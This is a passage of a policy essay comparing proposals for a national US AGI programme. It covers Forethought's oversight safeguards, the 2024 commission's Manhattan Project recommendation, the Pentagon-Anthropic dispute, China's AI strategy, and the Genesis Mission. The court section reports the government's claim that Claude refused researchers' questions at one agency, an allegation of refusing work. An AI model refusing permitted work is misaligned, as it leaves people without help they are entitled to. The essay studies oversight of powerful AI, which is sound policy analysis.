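Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters much more than the number of projects. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* shows what a fairly good state project might look like, without taking a position on whether to have one.

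The project's central safeguard would be a board of technical experts. Congress would give the board legal power to approve or forbid important steps, such as training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. The project would have to stop at fixed checkpoints and make a positive case that continuing was safe. Either technical staff or leaders could call an emergency pause. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people responsible for reducing that risk would not be assessing their own work.

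*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* makes its most practical proposals about how bad news would reach senior decision-makers. Technical teams would report on their models at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Emergency reports would go through a system based on CRITIC, which has carried urgent intelligence to the American president since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Researchers with safety concerns could also use a dissent channel, which would have to resolve the dispute. Someone else would represent them so that they could stay anonymous.

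These measures would protect much better against accidents than against a leader who wanted to misuse the project. They mostly depend on leaders wanting to know about danger and obeying the board. Under the proposal, a geopolitics division would prepare plans for an "internal power grab", but that division would be part of the organisation that had been taken over. Forethought asks what would stop a single project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, and says it has seen no convincing answer. Unlike a company, which may lose mistreated customers to a competitor, a state project that broke its own rules would face only the officials whose job was to enforce them.

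Forethought suggests two ways to limit what the central body may do. In the first, a single project could do only safety testing and the initial training of large models. It would have to give several private companies access to models close to the state of the art, which they could adapt and offer to customers. In the second, several companies could continue to train models but would need a central body's approval for any that were significantly more capable. The second design seems safer because it would give officials a veto without giving them a superintelligence of their own.

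### A president or a few chief executives

Leaving superintelligence with the people who run AI companies would also be unsafe. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures, Nick Marsh compares four ways the world might reach AGI. His first choice is an international agreement to slow down. His second is for the US government to build a lead of at least a year and use it to work on alignment, while sabotaging projects that won't cooperate. He thinks this would concentrate power considerably, because leaders could claim that secrecy and exclusive access were necessary to win. But he ranks it above any plan that leaves the companies in charge, because he considers it extremely likely that at least one would rush to build a superintelligence it couldn't control.

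Marsh also thinks that much of the danger of concentrated power comes from "lab leaders acting in secret", and that the United States is fairly resistant to coups. He may be right about the country today, but his confidence has the same weakness as Aschenbrenner's, because part of that resistance comes from the fact that coups have needed many people until now.

People with very different politics argue against private control of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner does so despite calling himself a big believer in the private sector. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues from the left that a weapon of mass destruction cannot be left to "oligarchs". Both make a strong case that no chief executive should hold such power, but nationalisation would not by itself distribute it more widely. The Harrises want something like the nuclear chain of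 command so that no one person can use superintelligence unchecked. That is an odd model, since an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the intelligence explosion is fast, the first project to build AGI might decide what happens to everyone else. The project could hand power back, for instance by publishing its models, but only if it chose to. A handful of executives would make that choice at a private company, while a president and a few appointees would make it under Aschenbrenner's Project. The president has at least won an election and can lose the next one, but he also already commands the army and the police, which a company doesn't. Several companies under effective public oversight would leave neither the president nor any executive in sole control. *ai centralization and the one ring*,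 a deliberately one-sided essay against a single project, concedes that the main drawback of having separate developers is that they may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

Marsh proposes oversight that doesn't depend on who builds the models. Congress would set up a joint committee on AGI with its own expert staff and access to classified material. The committee would spend about two years investigating how the country should prepare, and it could compel company leaders to testify and hand over confidential information. Congress changes less abruptly than a presidential administration, and its members disagree with one another, which makes it harder for one person to capture. But Congress also moves slowly, and Marsh admits that few members yet understand the subject.

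### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government can press a single laboratory hard even without a national project, as its 2026 dispute with Anthropic showed. The Defense Department wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", without the company's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that such surveillance violates Americans' fundamental rights and that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

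On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would designate the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March under two laws, barring defence contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. Anthropic estimates that it has lost billions of dollars in business as a result, according to Adevărul.

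Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California struck one down as "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

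The appeals court required only that Hegseth's decision be reasonable, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. Officials feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. The majority thought this was reason enough, even if Anthropic meant no harm. The dissenting judge read the law as requiring malicious intent.

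This is essentially Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command. A private company, run by executives nobody elected, had claimed a say over how the armed forces could use a tool they had come to rely on. The objection has some merit, but the Pentagon had the ordinary remedy of buying from someone else, and it soon had agreements with eight other technology companies.

Part of the court's reasoning could also apply to other AI developers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The judges still found it relevant that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, which is true of most AI developers.

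In October, seventeen former national security officials who served under presidents of both parties asked the full court to reconsider. They point out that Hegseth announced his decision four days before he formally made it, and they warn that the ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A think tank aligned with Trump sided with the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026). The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that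 favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic could hold out because it was an independent company. It had other customers, more people began using Claude after the dispute, and investors still bought its shares. It could also sue, and the dispute took place in public. In a merged project, the same disagreement would have been an internal matter between officials and researchers who depended on those officials for jobs and computers. A researcher who objected could have used a dissent channel, if the project had one, or resigned.

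Having several companies did less to prevent the uses Anthropic objected to. Once the Pentagon had other suppliers, Anthropic's refusal mainly determined which company's model the Pentagon would use. Only a law that applied to the government could rule out AI-enabled mass surveillance, and Congress could pass one whether the country had one AGI project or several.

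## The 2024 congressional commission's call to race for AGI

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to start one. Congress had created the commission in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Commissioner Michael Kuiken explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress approved closer trade but wanted someone to keep track of both China and the executive branch afterwards.

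Party leaders in Congress appoint the commission's twelve members, who can only advise. The members usually hold six hearings a year, each with a Republican and a Democratic co-chair, and then send Congress a report. For the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), they heard 59 witnesses and received classified briefings, and they approved it unanimously.

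The first of the report's 32 recommendations, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to fund those contracts. It also wanted Congress to direct the secretary of defence to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in the government's system for defence orders. The commission did not specify a budget, deadline or agency.

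Multiyear contracts matter because Congress normally approves spending one year at a time. A company that builds a data centre for the government could lose its customer in the next budget, and a longer contract reduces that risk.

The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, and said these systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that these are different standards. The first is roughly the usual meaning of AGI, and the second is closer to superintelligence. The definition therefore leaves unclear which goal Congress would be funding.

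### What a DX rating does

The Defense Priorities and Allocations System is a set of rules that lets the government put its defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. It has two ratings, DO and DX. A supplier must put DO orders ahead of unrated orders, and DX orders ahead of both. The Pentagon keeps DX for a few programmes, such as nuclear missiles.

An order for AI chips would work like this:

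1. The secretary or deputy secretary of defence approves a DX rating for the programme. The rating applies to orders placed for that programme, so an "item" such as a chip has no priority until somebody orders it.
2. The programme, or one of its contractors, sends the chip company an order marked with the rating and a delivery date.
3. The company has ten working days to accept or reject the order. It must generally accept if it sells such chips, and it can't charge more than it charges other customers. If it can't meet the date, it must offer the earliest date it can.
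4. The company delays other customers' orders as far as necessary to deliver on time.
5. It puts the same rating on its own orders for memory and other parts, and its suppliers must then do the same.

A DX rating changes who gets chips but doesn't increase the supply. If Nvidia has already sold everything it can make, each chip for the programme has to come out of another customer's delivery. Many of those customers are American AI and cloud companies that the commission wanted to fund, so the rating might mostly move chips from one American developer to another. The rating would probably help more with electrical transformers, which AI companies compete for with other industries. It also has no legal force over the factories in Taiwan that make most AI chips.

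The Defense Production Act of 1950 authorises the ratings. Anyone who wilfully disobeys a rated order can face a fine or up to a year in prison, while a company that obeys is protected from lawsuits by customers whose orders it delayed as a result. The act also lets the president decide how much of the supply of materials, services and facilities goes to national defence. The government can lend companies money or promise to buy their output so that they expand production, which would do more to relieve a chip shortage than any rating. It can approve agreements between competitors and give them a defence against antitrust claims. It can also demand information, and in 2023 the Biden administration used this power to make AI developers report on their largest training runs.

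The original act let the government seize property and control wages and prices, but Congress allowed those powers to lapse in 1953. The government now cannot use a rating to take over a company or its model weights, or to merge companies. The act's priority power also excludes employment contracts, so officials could not order researchers to join the programme.

Dean Ball, writing in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that week, thought the rating would still come close to "command-and-control powers" over anything the programme needed. He expected the government to get priority on every chip Nvidia sold, every chip already in the big cloud companies' data centres, and every model made by a company working on AGI. He is broadly right about new chips and cloud computing that companies already sell. But a supplier can normally refuse an order for something it keeps for its own use and has not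 sold in the past two years. A laboratory with an unreleased model could use that exception, unless the Commerce Department overruled it. An allocation order might reach further, but the commission asked only for a rating.

### The commissioners' case for a race

Kuiken, a former Senate aide, proposed the programme to his fellow commissioners. He told a hearing that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024). He told Axios (2025) that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. He expected the programme to work through contracts with AI companies, and noted that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also relied on industry contracts.

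His best argument was that China might at any time turn out to be further ahead than the commission thought. He had told the other commissioners to assume this and not wait for the intelligence agencies to confirm it. A few weeks before the interview, the Chinese company DeepSeek had seemed to prove him right by releasing R1, a model nearly as good as the best American ones.

This argument doesn't require proof that China is racing, because a large programme takes years to organise and a government that waits for proof may start too late. Even Ball quoted an analyst, Dylan Patel, who thought China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months and fill it with pooled chips, though it had not yet done so. If China can start that quickly, its present restraint is not very reassuring.

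No evidence could count against this argument, because it implies that the United States should race whether or not American intelligence finds a Chinese AGI project, since a project it failed to find might still exist. The same reasoning would justify a crash programme for any technology that might prove decisive. The argument needs at least an estimate of how likely such a surprise is and how much the race itself might provoke China into starting a project.

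Kuiken also did not give enough support for the word "perpetual." The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for only four years, partly because Soviet spies copied its work. A lead in AGI might last longer if the AI could keep improving itself, as Aschenbrenner expects, but that argument appears in neither Kuiken's remarks nor the recommendation.

Axios asked Kuiken about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. He replied that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that people would have to confront them. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, worried less about a lack of regulation than about complacency while China "surged ahead". The recommendation sets no conditions for testing or controlling the AI it would fund.

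### Ball's objection that AGI is more like electricity

Ball found no other mention of AGI or a Manhattan Project in the nearly 800-page report, although one chapter discusses competition over AI in detail. He suspected that some of the commissioners had inserted the idea as a trial balloon. Kuiken's account partly supports this, since the idea was his, but his colleagues knew about it. Cleveland says in her *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024) that the commissioners voted on which ten recommendations were most important, and that this one came first.

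Ball mainly complained that the commission had neither justified nor designed the programme. It didn't say who would lead the programme, whether the top AI companies would merge, or who would choose between their different technical approaches. It also didn't say whether foreign researchers could take part or whether the public could use the result. Ball also pointed out that the government was conducting antitrust investigations into some of the companies it would need.

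Kuiken told Axios that the commission had left the practical arrangements to the executive branch. That is a fair answer about the form of the contracts, which an advisory body can hardly draft, but a poor one about mergers and public access, which Congress would need to know about before deciding whether it wanted the programme.

Ball also doubted the comparison with the bomb. No modern armed force could operate without electricity or computers, but people don't think of its most fearsome weapons as "electrical". Electricity runs the factories that make the weapons and the systems that supply and direct them. If AGI is a technology like these, a country benefits from using it widely, and a project to acquire it first seems as odd as a Manhattan Project for electricity. Ball added that many of the military uses the report described, such as autonomous drones, probably don't depend on large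 general-purpose models.

His analogy is strongest against the claim of a permanent disadvantage, since the first countries to adopt electricity did not keep later ones from catching up. It is weaker if AGI can do research by itself, including research on better AI, because electricity could not improve itself in this way. Much of the disagreement between Ball and Kuiken therefore depends on how quickly AI could improve itself, which the commission did not discuss in its recommendation.

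Ball also questioned whether AGI would really need data centres costing $100 billion, and he expected the next large models to disappoint. His doubt about the spending has held up poorly, and American companies evidently didn't share it. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to an estimate that Luong (2026) cites in *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the commission. But the size of that investment makes it harder to answer another of Ball's questions, which was what the government would add. Berg and Ho estimate that a programme at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would cost about $122 billion a year, about a third of what those four companies spent.

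### Whether China is racing for AGI

When the report came out, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely found no evidence of this in the report. He found that China wanted to lead the world in AI and make its industry less vulnerable to American restrictions, but neither aim requires a project to build AGI.

Lovely also found basic mistakes in the report, which refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and describes OpenAI as a model. These errors make it doubtful that an AI specialist checked the text, but they have no bearing on what China's leaders intend. Lovely himself relied mainly on a 2017 Chinese government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and build an AI industry worth a trillion yuan. The plan sounds like ordinary industrial policy, but it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted seven years later. Lovely was careful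 not to rule out that China was racing to build AGI.

Better evidence has appeared since, much of it from American official bodies that have good reason to be suspicious of China. Luong describes a Chinese strategy of spreading AI through the economy. In August 2025 China's State Council, the central government's cabinet, centred its AI policy on widespread adoption, with an "AI+ Initiative" that set targets for using AI in science, industry and public services. Local governments support this with cheap electricity, and some have offered to cut data centres' power bills by up to half. Most Chinese laboratories publish their model weights and charge much less than their American competitors. As more factories and robots use the models, they produce data that companies can use to improve the models.

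Luong also explains that the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, often translated as "artificial general intelligence", refers in Chinese policy documents to AI with broad abilities and doesn't imply that a system matches human intelligence. Officials use it in connection with aims such as higher manufacturing productivity. An American who reads that Beijing is promoting "AGI" could easily take this as proof of a race.

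China's spending doesn't look like a crash programme either. The estimate of at least $350 billion for the four American companies in 2025 puts China's major cloud providers at less than $40 billion. Another estimate puts total Chinese spending at $98 billion, still far below the American figure. The largest Chinese training run in Luong's comparison, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest American one, for xAI's Grok 4, used 5 × 10²⁶, about 33 times as much.

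But China may be spending less on frontier training because it can't get the chips. Luong leaves open whether China's strategy is a preference or an adaptation to American export controls. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes the strategy to both industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus. The difference matters for Kuiken's argument because a government that prefers adoption will probably continue with it, whereas one that lacks chips might start a large AGI project as soon as it had enough.

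The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in November 2026 that Beijing wants "control of the full AI stack", from chips to applications, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026). The committee thinks this would strengthen China's armed forces and help the country withstand foreign pressure. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), a US commission similarly found in its latest report that China's armed forces are seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, that Chinese manufacturers still lag behind, and that the gap in computing power remains significant.

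A joint investigation that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the same month instead describes the release of open-weight models as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. None of its five main findings concerns a state project to build AGI.

These are serious accusations, and a country can threaten American interests without trying to build AGI. But the committees making them would have had a strong incentive to publicise a Chinese Manhattan Project if they could document one. Some Chinese companies do want to build AGI, and DeepSeek says so openly, but that doesn't amount to a state programme. The public evidence up to late 2026 fits a policy of adoption and self-sufficiency much better than a state race for AGI. It can't rule out a secret project, though one that pooled enough scarce chips to compete with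 American companies would be hard to hide.

The commission has had difficulty finding out for itself. Kuiken led a delegation to China in July 2026, the commission's first visit in seven years, and complained that it could not get many of the meetings it wanted, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, told the site's readers that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in American policy rather than a neutral investigator, and so sees little benefit in letting technology executives speak frankly to it.

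### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project also began with fear of a rival. Two chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, so the fear of a German bomb was reasonable. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research, though German physicists continued modest work on reactors. The Allies did not know this, and the Manhattan Project grew to its full size over the next two years.

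In November 1944, American intelligence officers following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress the Germans had made toward a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left the project that December. He had worked on the bomb because he thought only the threat of retaliation in kind could deter Hitler. Once he learned that Germany had abandoned its own effort, he no longer had a reason to stay.

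Rotblat later recalled that many of his colleagues said they stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others because they feared for their careers. He also remembered Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. He recounted this decades later, and historians have questioned it. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb ten weeks later.

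This history doesn't show that the United States was wrong to start. Nobody in 1942 could have known that Germany would give up, and a German monopoly on the bomb would have been disastrous. Kuiken could argue the same about China. But by the time the fear of Germany had faded, the project had factories, staff and another enemy, and few people with the power to stop it had a reason to.

A programme on the commission's model could become just as hard to stop. Multiyear contracts would give large companies a direct interest in continuing it, and the armed forces would soon find uses for its products. Congress could guard against this by requiring regular intelligence findings on whether China was pursuing AGI, and by letting the programme's funding lapse unless members voted to renew it. The commission's recommendation includes no such review.

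Kuiken's advice to assume the worst guards only against underestimating a rival. Americans did underestimate the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than most of them had expected. But they overestimated Germany's bomb project and, in the late 1950s, the Soviet missile force. Lovely compares the claim about a Chinese AGI race to this "missile gap", when politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four, while the United States had dozens.

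### What Congress and the commission did next

There is no public record of Congress establishing or funding the AGI programme by December 2026. When Kuiken and Schriver were promoting it to members in February 2025, Axios noted that Congress was mainly occupied with the budget. Congress did adopt another of the commission's ten key recommendations in 2025, when it voted to repeal the duty exemption for imported parcels worth less than $800. That exemption had lost support in both parties, whereas an AGI programme would have needed a great deal of new money and a decision about who should control the result.

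The commission has since turned to other proposals. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a plan to combine the agencies that enforce export controls and sanctions. In the same report, the commission urged Congress to fund a large quantum technology initiative, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

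By the time the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) appeared that November, Schriver chaired the commission and Kuiken was vice chair. Its two technology chapters deal with China's use of data and its attempt to control every stage of AI production, "from Wafer to Weights". Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary (2026) describes the main AI proposals among its 30 recommendations:

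- Anyone using Chinese open-weight models for critical infrastructure, national security or sensitive personal data would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited authorisation.
- Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales did not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needed.
- A new "American Data Initiative" would coordinate how the federal government manages its data and identifies which of it is valuable.

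These proposals respond to a rival that gains ground through cheap models, chips and industrial data, which is much closer to the China Luong describes. None of them is a programme to acquire AGI. Kuiken has not publicly renounced the race, and he could reasonably want both such a programme and these proposals. But in August 2026, when discussing the commission's work on Chinese data, he called a national data strategy its most important recommendation.

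## Civilian and company-led versions of a national AI programme

Five months after the US-China commission asked Congress for a Manhattan Project for AGI, Chessen and Martell replied that the commission had chosen the wrong precedent. They agreed that the United States should lead in AGI, but if that required a very large national programme, they wanted it to be public and civilian, like Apollo. A few months later, the economist Sebastien Laye proposed copying the programme that produced Covid vaccines. In November 2025, President Trump set up the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, although its purpose is quite different.

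### An Apollo programme for AGI

Chessen and Martell oppose secrecy mainly because they think it would undermine trust. They argue that people won't adopt a technology they distrust, and that distrust usually leads to over-regulation. They cite nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years. Its adoption still slowed dramatically because the public associated reactors with nuclear weapons and feared invisible radiation. They expect a secret military AGI project to make people suspicious of AI in the same way.

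The example of nuclear power supports openness less well than Chessen and Martell suppose. American power companies ran their reactors quite publicly, but people still associated nuclear power with bombs. High construction costs also held the industry back. An open AI programme could meet the same suspicion if the armed forces used its models, as Chessen and Martell think they should. The September 2026 poll on superintelligence also showed that Americans can dislike AI without a secret project.

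A more practical argument is that secrecy would fail. Researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and knowledge of how to build on it has since spread around the world. Chessen and Martell think that trying to keep this knowledge secret would mainly slow Americans down. But they want to protect expensive models from theft, so their programme would need guarded data centres and probably some vetting of staff. Publishing research while guarding the models' weights is coherent, but it involves more secrecy than the name "Apollo" suggests.

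They also doubt that the United States could outbuild China. Training larger models takes data centres and power plants, and China is very good at building both. It planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and by their figures it adds generating capacity five times as fast as the United States. American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips, but it can use older chips in greater numbers and more efficiently.

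So far chips have mattered more than power stations, and American companies have far outspent their Chinese rivals on AI infrastructure. That lead could shrink if China learned to make better chips, and its electricity would then matter much more. But the doubt about construction is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan, because the programme also aims to expand American energy production rapidly, particularly from nuclear fission. The best defence is that the extra electricity would be useful even if AGI never arrived.

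The programme's first aim is to spread AI through the economy. This follows the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a country's technological power depends mainly on how widely it uses new inventions. The programme would therefore pay for AI education and for offices that help small businesses adopt AI, much as agricultural extension offices teach farmers new methods. It would also back specific civilian uses, such as personalised teaching and health care.

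The research aims are closer to Hammond's and McGinnis's. The government would pay for safety and security research, and for technical approaches that companies neglect because they have invested heavily in transformers. That funding would make the United States less likely to be surprised if China succeeded with one of those approaches. The programme would also build a national data collection, including records of how human experts solve difficult problems and data from machines that act in the physical world. American diplomats would present the programme as peaceful science to avoid provoking a military race.

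Much of this would be worth doing even without AGI, which is a strength if AGI comes late. It also makes the programme very unlike Apollo. NASA had one goal, and its success was easy to judge. An agency responsible for schools, power stations, safety research and small businesses would have no goal that clear, which is the weakness Stine found in the energy programmes of the 1970s. Chessen and Martell do not name an agency to run their programme or set a budget. Apollo was also a race against a rival, so the comparison might not reassure a Chinese official.

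### An Operation Warp Speed for AI

Laye, who is also an AI entrepreneur, made his proposal in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). He had studied a workshop at which six professional forecasters and five policy experts discussed the government's role in advanced AI. Many of them doubted that the state could manage AI development directly, because private companies employ nearly all of the leading researchers. Laye concluded that a new Manhattan Project was not feasible and suggested a public-private partnership like Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme of 2020.

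Operation Warp Speed cost about $18 billion, according to You On AI's *Operation Warp Speed*. It worked largely by taking financial risks that companies would not take alone. A drug company normally waits for trial results before mass-producing a vaccine, because a failed trial would make the stock worthless. The government paid companies to manufacture during the trials, so doses were ready to ship if a vaccine worked, and taxpayers lost the money if it failed.

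The programme used two kinds of contract. Moderna received nearly $1 billion towards development, which the government would have lost if the vaccine had failed. Pfizer paid for its own development and bore the risk of failure, but the government committed in advance to buy about $2 billion of doses. It would pay only once regulators had authorised the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered the doses.

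The government also spread its bets, much as Groves had done with uranium. It backed six vaccines, two for each of three technologies. American regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020, a third in February 2021 and a fourth in 2022, but never authorised the other two. Paying for some failures was sensible, since nobody could have predicted with confidence in the spring of 2020 which vaccines would succeed.

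Laye wanted to aim this kind of effort at "AIR-10", an automated AI researcher that could fit ten years of AI progress into one year. The government would define AIR-10 and set tests for it, fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups, and coordinate computing power. It would also protect the work from foreign spies, bring in allies and manage what the public learned. He did not include advance purchases, which would be the easiest part of the vaccine programme to copy.

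An advance purchase of AIR-10 would work like Pfizer's contract. The government would promise to buy, say, $10 billion of access to the first systems that passed its test, and would pay nothing if none did. AI companies hardly need this promise, because a machine that could do ten years of AI research in one would have plenty of buyers, and its developer might prefer to keep it. Even a commitment as large as the vaccine programme's whole budget would be only about 5 per cent of what Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent on AI infrastructure in 2025.

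Such a contract would be more useful for things that private customers don't pay enough for, most clearly security. The think tank IFP has proposed a national "sprint" to reach Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale of protections for model weights, which is meant to withstand the most capable state hackers. The government could promise to rent the first data centres that met the standard, and pay only after its own hackers had tried and failed to break in. It could also fund several designs at once, since a failed design would cost money but endanger no one. IFP also asked the White House for research "moonshots" on AI reliability and security, some of which might suit the same kind of contract.

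Alignment would be much harder to buy this way. McGinnis's objection to prizes applies equally to advance purchases, because a contract needs a test that both sides accept. AIR-10 has a milder version of the problem. To show that a system had made research ten times faster, officials would need to know how fast the research would have gone without it, and to monitor progress for months.

Operation Warp Speed's vaccines also had to pass trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, and an independent regulator could refuse them. Laye's plan includes tests of whether AIR-10 works, but not of whether it is safe to use. That is a serious omission, because Aschenbrenner expects automated AI research to set off an intelligence explosion. A faithful copy of Operation Warp Speed would give some agency the power to reject the product, however much the government had already spent on it.

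Laye was "certain" that with the right coordination his programme would produce AIR-10 within a year. The vaccine record doesn't support that confidence. Moderna had designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public, months before the government's vaccine programme existed, and researchers had been working on RNA vaccines for decades. The government sped up testing and manufacturing, but AIR-10 still had to be invented.

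### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), which called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission aims to use AI in science, not to build AGI or make AI safe. The order doesn't mention AGI or the danger of losing control of powerful AI, and its security rules mostly concern hackers, classified data and trade secrets.

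The Department of Energy (2025) set out to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which would take growth of about 7 per cent a year. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, applies the target to all American research and development, about $1 trillion a year. There is no agreed way to measure research productivity. Gil and the heads of two national laboratories declined to judge the mission by any single "moonshot".

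The main thing the department has to build is the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers are to use it to reach the national laboratories' supercomputers, cloud computing, federal scientific data and AI models trained for particular fields. AI agents would propose hypotheses and run parts of experiments, some of them in robotic laboratories. A materials scientist, for instance, might have a model suggest compounds, simulate the best ones on a supercomputer and send a few to a robot for testing. The order set deadlines in days, which work out as follows:

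| Deadline | What the energy secretary had to do |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 national challenges for the mission |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing resources available |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 22 July 2026 | Review the robotic laboratories and factories that AI could direct |
| 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
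| 24 November 2026 | Make the first annual report to the president |

Trump cited his general authority under the Constitution and the law, but no specific statute. An executive order directs how federal agencies use their existing powers and money. It can't appropriate new money, and this one creates no duties for private companies. A later president could cancel it in a day. Gil has therefore asked Congress for a law that would make the mission permanent, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

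The money has come in fairly small amounts. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the department began with $320 million in December 2025. Most of it went to national laboratories. The department then invited proposals for a further $293 million and received more than 5,000, which Gil called a departmental record. It chose 278 projects in July 2026 and had a portfolio of 297 by October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reported that the department also announced $159 million for second-phase projects and $96 million for early-career researchers that October.

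Much more money came from elsewhere in the government. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* reports that more than 15 agencies have committed over $5 billion in total. The Department of Veterans Affairs will train models on health records and genetic data to detect disease earlier, and the Department of Transportation will work on infrastructure design. Although a civilian department leads the mission, it isn't wholly civilian. The Pentagon and the agency responsible for nuclear warheads will use AI to speed up the design, testing and certification of weapons components.

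Even if the agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year, that would be about 4 per cent of Berg and Ho's annual figure for a programme on the Manhattan Project's scale. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027. Both chambers rejected the request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft in November would have provided at most $467.8 million for mission work across three offices, and a stopgap law was keeping the department's funding at the previous year's level until 11 December. Unlike Groves in the Manhattan Project's second year, Gil was still trying to persuade appropriators to fund his programme.

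Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mainly as computing time and access to their models. The mission's consortium grew from about 40 organisations in July to about 70 in November. Laboratories, universities and companies form teams that apply jointly for funding. The teams normally keep the rights to what they invent, and the government gets permission to use the inventions. These terms are attractive to companies, which also get to show scientists what their models can do.

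Some critics think the government is offsetting its new spending on AI for science with cuts to other research. Trump's science adviser acknowledged on the day he announced the $5 billion that overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Asad Ramzanali, a former Biden science official, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the mission should be part of a larger research portfolio and can't substitute for other agencies' work. Gil denies reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Even if he is right, cuts elsewhere would make the mission's target harder to reach, because AI tools need experiments to learn from and scientists to use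 them.

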